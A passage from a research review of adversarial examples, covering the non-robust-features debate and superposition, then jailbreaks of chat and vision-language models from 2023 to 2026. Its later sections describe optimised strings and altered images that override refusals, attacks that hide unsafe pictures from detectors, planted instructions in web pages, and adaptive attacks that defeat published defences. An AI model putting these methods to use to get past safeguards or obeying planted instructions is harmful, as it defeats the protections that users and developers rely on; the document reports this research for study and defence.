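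Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested a less surprising explanation. When labels are random, the visible content of a picture doesn't predict its label, so a network might learn from even a faint visible trace in the perturbation. An attack towards "plane", for example, might make pictures slightly bluer. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only robust features. After training on the random-label set, it reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10, so visible traces explain some of the 63.3%. After training on the next-class set, it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The next-class set therefore gives better evidence, even though the network trained on it was less accurate.

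In another comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh found a flaw in the definition. A mixture of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one can count as useful and non-robust, although its fragile part predicts nothing. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed, but replied that such mixtures can't explain the next-class result, because the attack would reverse only the useless part and leave the useful part paired with the wrong label.

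Eric Wallace showed that networks can also learn from other wrongly labelled data, such as a model's own mistakes on its training images. This suggested that the new network might just be copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues replied that copying can work only by passing on useful features. For example, a mediocre model might label a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green backgrounds. Another model can learn from this mistake that green suggests "frog", and so label some real frogs correctly.

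The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who made adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful features. The attack on a network f minimises

L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where L is the loss, t is the target label, y is the correct label, and the fᵢ are ten other networks of the same design. The altered image x′ has to fool f while the other ten still classify it correctly. Nakkiran compared this with a standard attack on CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to 8 levels out of 255, and then repeated the next-class experiment with both:

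| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the altered images: correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Network trained on the altered images: next-class label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

So whether the perturbations contain useful features depends on the attack. Nakkiran also built a problem with no non-robust features. Each picture is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 pictures until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of only 0.01 per pixel were then enough to change its answer on almost every test picture. When Nakkiran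 stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Here the weakness comes from fitting noise, much as the law of robustness would suggest.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to rule out bugs. They claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because standard attacks also exploit features that help classify ordinary images. This claim is more modest than the original paper's title, and Nakkiran's results are compatible with it. Those results even support the paper's explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since the examples from which a new network learned nothing about the correct labels also failed to fool other networks.

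Engstrom and colleagues also argued that networks can rely more on non-robust features than on visible ones, citing the 43.7% and 16.2% from the next-class experiment. The evidence for this is weaker. In Nakkiran's replication with the standard attack, the network relied only slightly more on the non-robust features under an ℓ2 budget (33.2% versus 27.3%), and it relied more on the visible ones under the ℓ∞ budget.

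### Do non-robust features help with other tasks?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful only to networks that learn from labels. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using Ilyas and colleagues' procedure, and trained models on them in four ways: ordinary training with labels, contrastive learning (matching differently altered copies of the same image), filling in hidden patches, and removing noise, as image generators do. To measure what a model had learned, they trained a linear classifier on its internal activations and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy that the same kind of training achieved on the original images.

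With contrastive learning, the robust set scored 0.791 on this measure, its lowest score across all four kinds of training, and the non-robust set scored 0.433. The non-robust set's lowest score was 0.307. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the design was the same.

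Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training, and they compare them to the meaningless patterns used in backdoor attacks. That comparison seems to go too far, because non-robust features help a network classify unaltered photographs, while a backdoor pattern occurs only where an attacker has put it. A model that learns to fill in missing patches also gains little from recording a pattern that hardly affects the pixels, even if that pattern predicts the label well. The results do show that two networks trained on the same images may not share weaknesses if they learn in different ways. The way of learning also mattered for the speech recognisers that had learned to predict hidden parts of recordings.

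They also found that the robust training set protected networks less than it had seemed to. In one test, a network trained on such a set got only 12.37% of images right when AutoAttack could change pixel values by up to 4 levels out of 255. The worst result among the four kinds of training was 0.23%. Removing non-robust features from the data does not replace adversarial training, at least with this method.

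It is still unclear what non-robust features look like. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that they respond to small patterns entangled with larger ones that people do recognise. If so, attacks made against a robust network should transfer especially well to other networks, because they have to alter the larger patterns that many networks share. The paper reports that they transfer better than attacks made against standard networks.

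### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition could make a network easy to fool even if no single feature were fragile. Researchers who study the insides of networks often treat each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three features if it places them 120 degrees apart:

- f₁ = (1, 0)
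- f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction (multiplying matching numbers and adding the results). If only feature 3 is active, with strength 1, its reading is 1, while features 1 and 2 both read −0.5. A ReLU turns negative readings into zero, so they do no harm. If an attacker then raises the strengths of features 1 and 2 by 0.3 each, each increase lowers the reading of feature 3 by 0.15. That reading falls to 0.7, although feature 3's own strength is still 1. With all three features at strength 1, the directions cancel and every reading is zero.

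Superposition therefore works well as long as few features are active at once, which is normally true of rare features. In general, if feature i has strength aᵢ, the reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(fᵢ·fⱼ), summed over every other feature i

The sum is the interference. Suppose feature j overlaps with each of 400 others by 0.1 or −0.1, which is roughly what happens when a layer holds five features per dimension. Suppose also that an attacker can change the features by a total of 0.1, measured in the ℓ2 norm. Changing only feature j would shift its reading by 0.1. Spreading the change evenly over the other 400 features, with the sign of each change matching the sign of the overlap, would change each by only 0.005 but shift the reading of feature j by 0.2. The linear argument uses the same arithmetic, with weights instead of overlaps.

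### Tests of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using tiny networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then try to reconstruct it. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack, and this vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They pointed out that superposition would also explain why robust networks are less accurate, since a robust network would have to represent fewer features. They hesitated to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks superposition accounts for.

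Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested for cause and effect in both directions. Their toy networks squeeze 100 features into 20 hidden units:

- h = Wx
- x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

A network can pack in more features when each one is active less often. Gorton and Lewis used this to control superposition, training 30 networks on data in which each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time. They changed each input by a tenth of the average input's length, in a direction chosen to increase the reconstruction error. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where they stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. In one comparison, the average interference in a normally trained network was about twice that in a robust one.

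This is good causal evidence, but changing how often features are active also changes the data on which the researchers measure robustness. They argue that this should make the effect look smaller than it is. Some adversarially trained networks were also more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so how the features overlap must matter, as well as how much.

These networks only reconstruct their inputs, so an attack cannot cause a wrong label. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports similar results for toy classifiers, and other researchers have reproduced those results. Robustness fell steadily as superposition increased. Attacks transferred between separately trained models because training can arrange their features in similar ways.

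Gorton and Lewis also ran a more realistic test, on ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which learn to describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. More superposition should make this harder. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations better in networks with stronger adversarial training, as the hypothesis predicts. There is at least one other explanation for this result, though Gorton and Lewis could think of none. A robust network may respond to less of the fine detail in a photograph, which would make its activations simpler to describe however it stores its features.

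They also counted active features in an ordinary ResNet18. In its last stage, the average rose from 126 on unaltered images to 351 under a many-step attack, but only to 128 under the fast gradient sign method. The rise to 351 fits the idea that attackers exploit interference between many features. It would also fit any attack that produces unusual activations, which an autoencoder might describe badly.

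### Which features does adversarial training remove?

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi combines the two explanations. He argues that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and therefore less superposition. Elimadi used the same kind of toy network but decided in advance which features were robust. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong (multiplied by 6) and 70 were faint (multiplied by 0.2). At all four activity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 faint features. At two of these levels, the normally trained network kept all 100.

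The set-up makes this close match almost inevitable. The attack could change an input by roughly 1, a tenth of the average input's length, while a faint feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker could therefore swamp any faint feature, and a model that ignores one adds at most 0.04 to its squared error. In this experiment "non-robust" only means faint, and there are no labels for a feature to predict. Elimadi acknowledges that this only approximates the features Ilyas and colleagues described and that the idea needs testing in real networks.

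### Telling the explanations apart

The two explanations make many of the same predictions. Both predict that an attack adds up many small effects, that the perturbation looks like noise because it involves many unrelated patterns, and that a robust network loses features and, with them, some accuracy. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition can even explain the networks that learned from wrong labels, because the interfering features are useful.

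The two explanations differ on what a perturbation contains. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a perturbation towards "cat" adds faint but real evidence of a cat, and it would still fool a network that stored every feature in its own dimension. If superposition is the cause, the added features may be unrelated to cats and merely overlap with the cat features in that particular network. A network with more room for the same features would then resist the attack.

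Superposition can't be the only cause of adversarial examples. Linear classifiers have them too, including the one in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, and a linear classifier has no hidden layer in which to pack features. Superposition might still explain why Nakkiran's examples fooled one network but not others of the same design. Networks could learn the same features and still differ in how some of them overlap.

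The evidence for non-robust features also comes from more realistic models than the evidence for superposition does. Ilyas and colleagues used full-sized networks, although on small images and a simplified version of ImageNet. The causal evidence for superposition comes from toy models, and the ResNet18 results don't show how much superposition contributes to a real network's vulnerability to adversarial examples.

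A more decisive experiment would change how much the features overlap in a trained image classifier while keeping the features the same. Making the network wider would not be enough, because a wider network might also learn more features. Researchers could also identify the features that a perturbation towards "cat" activates and check whether they are more common in ordinary photographs of cats. Both experiments require a reliable list of the network's features, and sparse autoencoders so far provide only an approximate one.

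## General-purpose language models, 2023 to 2026

A chat model writes a reply to whatever a person types, rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels, and many models also accept pictures and sound. Developers train these models to follow instructions but refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. By 2023 public chatbots usually refused such requests when asked directly, and researchers wanted to know whether adversarial inputs could make them comply.

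### What counts as an error

The usual definition of an adversarial example requires a correct label that stays the same when the input is changed, but most requests to a chat model have no single correct answer. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) therefore counted an attack as successful if it made a model produce text that its developers had trained it not to produce. In practice, they checked the reply for toxic words. This check was crude, since one reply contained swearing at the user followed by a note that it was a joke. With pictures, researchers can stay closer to the usual definition by testing whether the model describes something that isn't there.

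Many well-known jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden answers, rely on ordinary persuasion, such as posing as a researcher. Carlini and colleagues call this social engineering and distinguish it from inputs that a program has optimised, which often mean nothing to a reader. The meaningless inputs continue the older phenomenon of adversarial images, because adding gibberish to a forbidden request doesn't change what a person thinks the request means, just as adding a faint pattern to a picture of a panda doesn't change what a person sees. A cover story does change the apparent meaning, and it might fool a person too. Programs can also search for persuasive sentences, so the distinction depends on whether the added text means anything to a reader rather than on whether a person or a program wrote it.

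### Pictures were easier to attack than text

Carlini and colleagues first tried existing text attacks on open models. The better attack made GPT-2, which had no safety training, produce the chosen toxic text up to 84% of the time. Against Vicuna, a chat model with some safety training, it succeeded at most 8% of the time.

The attacks may have failed because Vicuna was robust or because they were weak. To find out which, the researchers built tests with known solutions. They ran GPT-2 on huge numbers of short texts until they found some that produced a rare, harmless continuation, then checked whether the attacks could find any text with the same effect. The better attack solved 11.1% of these tests, and only 30.6% when it could use ten times as much text. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore weak evidence that Vicuna was robust.

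Pixel values vary almost continuously, so the usual gradient methods work on pictures. Carlini and colleagues attacked three open vision-language models, one of them in two versions. These models convert a picture into the kind of internal numbers that represent words, then pass those numbers to a language model. The attack succeeded every time, with average ℓ2 changes between 0.86 and 3.91. The researchers measured them on pictures of random static, so the figures don't show how a photograph would look after the attack.

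"Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?" conjectured that a better search would find adversarial text that worked as well as adversarial images did. It also expected new weaknesses in models that accept sound. Speech recognisers such as Whisper were already easy to attack.

### Strings that sometimes transfer

A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, reported a better search, related to the one behind universal text triggers. It produced meaningless strings that made chat models answer requests they would normally refuse. The researchers developed the strings on open models and then tried them on commercial ones, using 388 harmful requests. The table shows how many requests each model answered, counting a success if any of several strings worked:

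| Model | Request alone | With the strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

Allowing several attempts raised these figures considerably. The best single short string worked on 47.4% of the requests for GPT-3.5 and 34.5% for GPT-4. Zou and colleagues suggest that the strings worked so well on the GPT models because Vicuna, one of the open models they used, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. This would fit the idea that attacks transfer between models that have learned the same features.

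Transfer proved less reliable than these results suggested. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested such strings on 13 open models. They reproduced the success against GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Results on the open models were inconsistent, and on three of them the strings from the earlier set-up had no effect on average. Strings made for one size of Meta's open model Llama 2 did not reliably work on another.

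The kind of safety training seemed to affect how easily a model could be attacked. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers often resisted even strings made specifically for them. On the larger Llama 2, such strings raised the rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Models trained only to imitate good answers were much easier to attack, even though they refused many harmful requests in normal use. But the low success rates could again reflect a weak search, and Meade and colleagues do not claim that the more resistant models have no effective strings.

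### Pictures that override refusals

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, looked for pictures that would make many models comply with harmful requests. They tested more than 40 open models. A picture optimised against one model or against eight always worked on those models, but it transferred little or not at all to others, even when they shared the same vision component or the same language model.

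The exceptions were models that were near-copies of each other. In one test, the models started out identical and were trained on overlapping data. A score for harmful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on the models that weren't attacked, and reached about 87.5% on the one that was. Attacks transferred much more strongly when they targeted a larger group of near-copies at once.

An attacker with full access to a small open model can design an attack directly on it instead of transferring one from another model. In *JaiLIP*, Mia and Amini (2025) altered a picture for each of two such models, then gave the models prompts from a collection used to test for toxic text. The share of toxic replies rose from 33.7% to 69.2% for BLIP-2 and from 28.0% to 66.4% for MiniGPT-4. Mia and Amini call the changes imperceptible, but their picture for BLIP-2 scored only 0.474 on the structural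 similarity index, below the average for the easily noticed alterations in *Fighting Fire with Fire*.

A Florida International University news article about this work describes small models of the kind businesses use as particularly susceptible (FIU, 2026). The experiments do not establish this, because both models used the same 13-billion-parameter language model and the researchers did not compare them with larger ones.

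### Commercial models that misdescribe pictures

Making commercial models misdescribe a picture has been much easier. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 photographs, each towards a different chosen picture, using only versions of CLIP as surrogates. They then showed the altered photographs to ten commercial models. A language model judged that a model's description of the altered photograph matched its description of the chosen picture 77.1% of the time on average. The rate was 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude 4.6 and 80.9% for Gemini 3.1.

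These changes could reach 16 brightness levels out of 255. On six of the models, the average success rate fell from 81.4% with a limit of 16 levels to 67.3% with a limit of 12 and 47.7% with a limit of 8. Six earlier attacks, tested on the same ten models with a limit of 16, had average success rates between 0.6% and 65.5%. A model that resists one transferred attack may therefore be easy to fool with a better one.

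Nie and colleagues also tested whether such changes could hide unsafe pictures from a model asked to detect them. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the original pictures but only 9.1% of the altered ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from the ordinary browser versions of chat models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All three described an altered image of a panda as a dog. Twelve years earlier, GoogLeNet had labelled an altered panda image a gibbon.

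People can sometimes see a change of 16 levels. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that people judged about 30% of the pictures from one earlier attack to be altered. When Nie and colleagues amplified their own perturbations, outlines related to the chosen picture appeared. The models may therefore be responding partly to faint shapes that people could also recognise if the shapes were stronger.

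These misdescriptions transfer but pictures that override refusals mostly don't, and the reason is not obvious. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proposes that attacks on raw inputs transfer but attacks on a model's internal representations do not, and reports this pattern in image classifiers. An attacker who wants to cause a misdescription has to change what the picture seems to show, and different vision systems learn to recognise many of the same things. Overriding a refusal may depend more on how a particular model passes pictures to its language component.

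Some of the ten commercial models have published parameters, but GPT, Claude and Gemini do not, so outsiders can't run white-box attacks on them. Such attacks might succeed more often than the transferred ones. Meade and colleagues point out that hidden filters and unannounced fixes also make it hard to tell whether the model itself is robust. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since these tests, and the attacks' success rates may differ on those.

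### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they can use more or less computation to do so. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more reasoning made two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning does not require defenders to predict what the attacker will do.

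Most of the tasks had a clear right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker had written to make it give a different number. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions. With enough reasoning, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero. Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three middle levels.

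More reasoning did not help with ambiguous requests for harmful information. An attacker could reword such a request until it showed no bad intent, and a helpful answer might then not break any rule. This is a weakness in the rules more than an adversarial example, because the right answer may have changed along with the request. Other inputs led the models, especially o1-mini, to reason less, which made them easier to attack. Attacks also succeeded more often when a model reasoned for unusually long, apparently because it was stuck in an unproductive loop.

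Wu, Xiang and colleagues found similar benefits in smaller open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), but more reasoning made the models less robust when the intermediate steps were exposed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, or when the attacked inputs resemble its training data.

Evidence that more reasoning helps models withstand altered pictures is mixed. Zaremba and colleagues found that it improved an o1 model's accuracy on pictures altered to fool Google's Bard. But it also improved accuracy on the unaltered versions, and the alterations were not designed for o1. High reasoning effort raised the success rate of Nie and colleagues' attack on GPT-5.5 from 64% to 70%. In an example from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, OpenAI's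 o3 expressed uncertainty about part of an altered picture and zoomed in on it, but still gave an answer close to the attacker's target. Presumably reasoning can't do much once the model's vision component has misinterpreted the picture.

### Defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions

Other defences give the model extra instructions, train it on known attacks or use a filter to screen its inputs and outputs. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences. The designers had generally tested them with fixed collections of old attacks or generic searches, and most had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Adaptive attacks, which had already defeated many image defences, succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Against one model trained to ignore planted instructions, the success rate was 96%, compared with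 2% on a standard test. Attacks got past the most resistant of four filters 71% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues recommend attacks that produce readable text, so their results are mostly about persuasion and deceptive instructions. They considered gradient attacks on text "still unreliable". They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively succeeded every time on a selected set of cases, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. With image classifiers, by contrast, simple gradient programs find adversarial examples far better than people can.

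Automated text attacks have since improved. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised search algorithms that outperformed more than 30 earlier ones on open-weight models. This result supports the 2023 conjecture that weak search had made text models look safer than they were.
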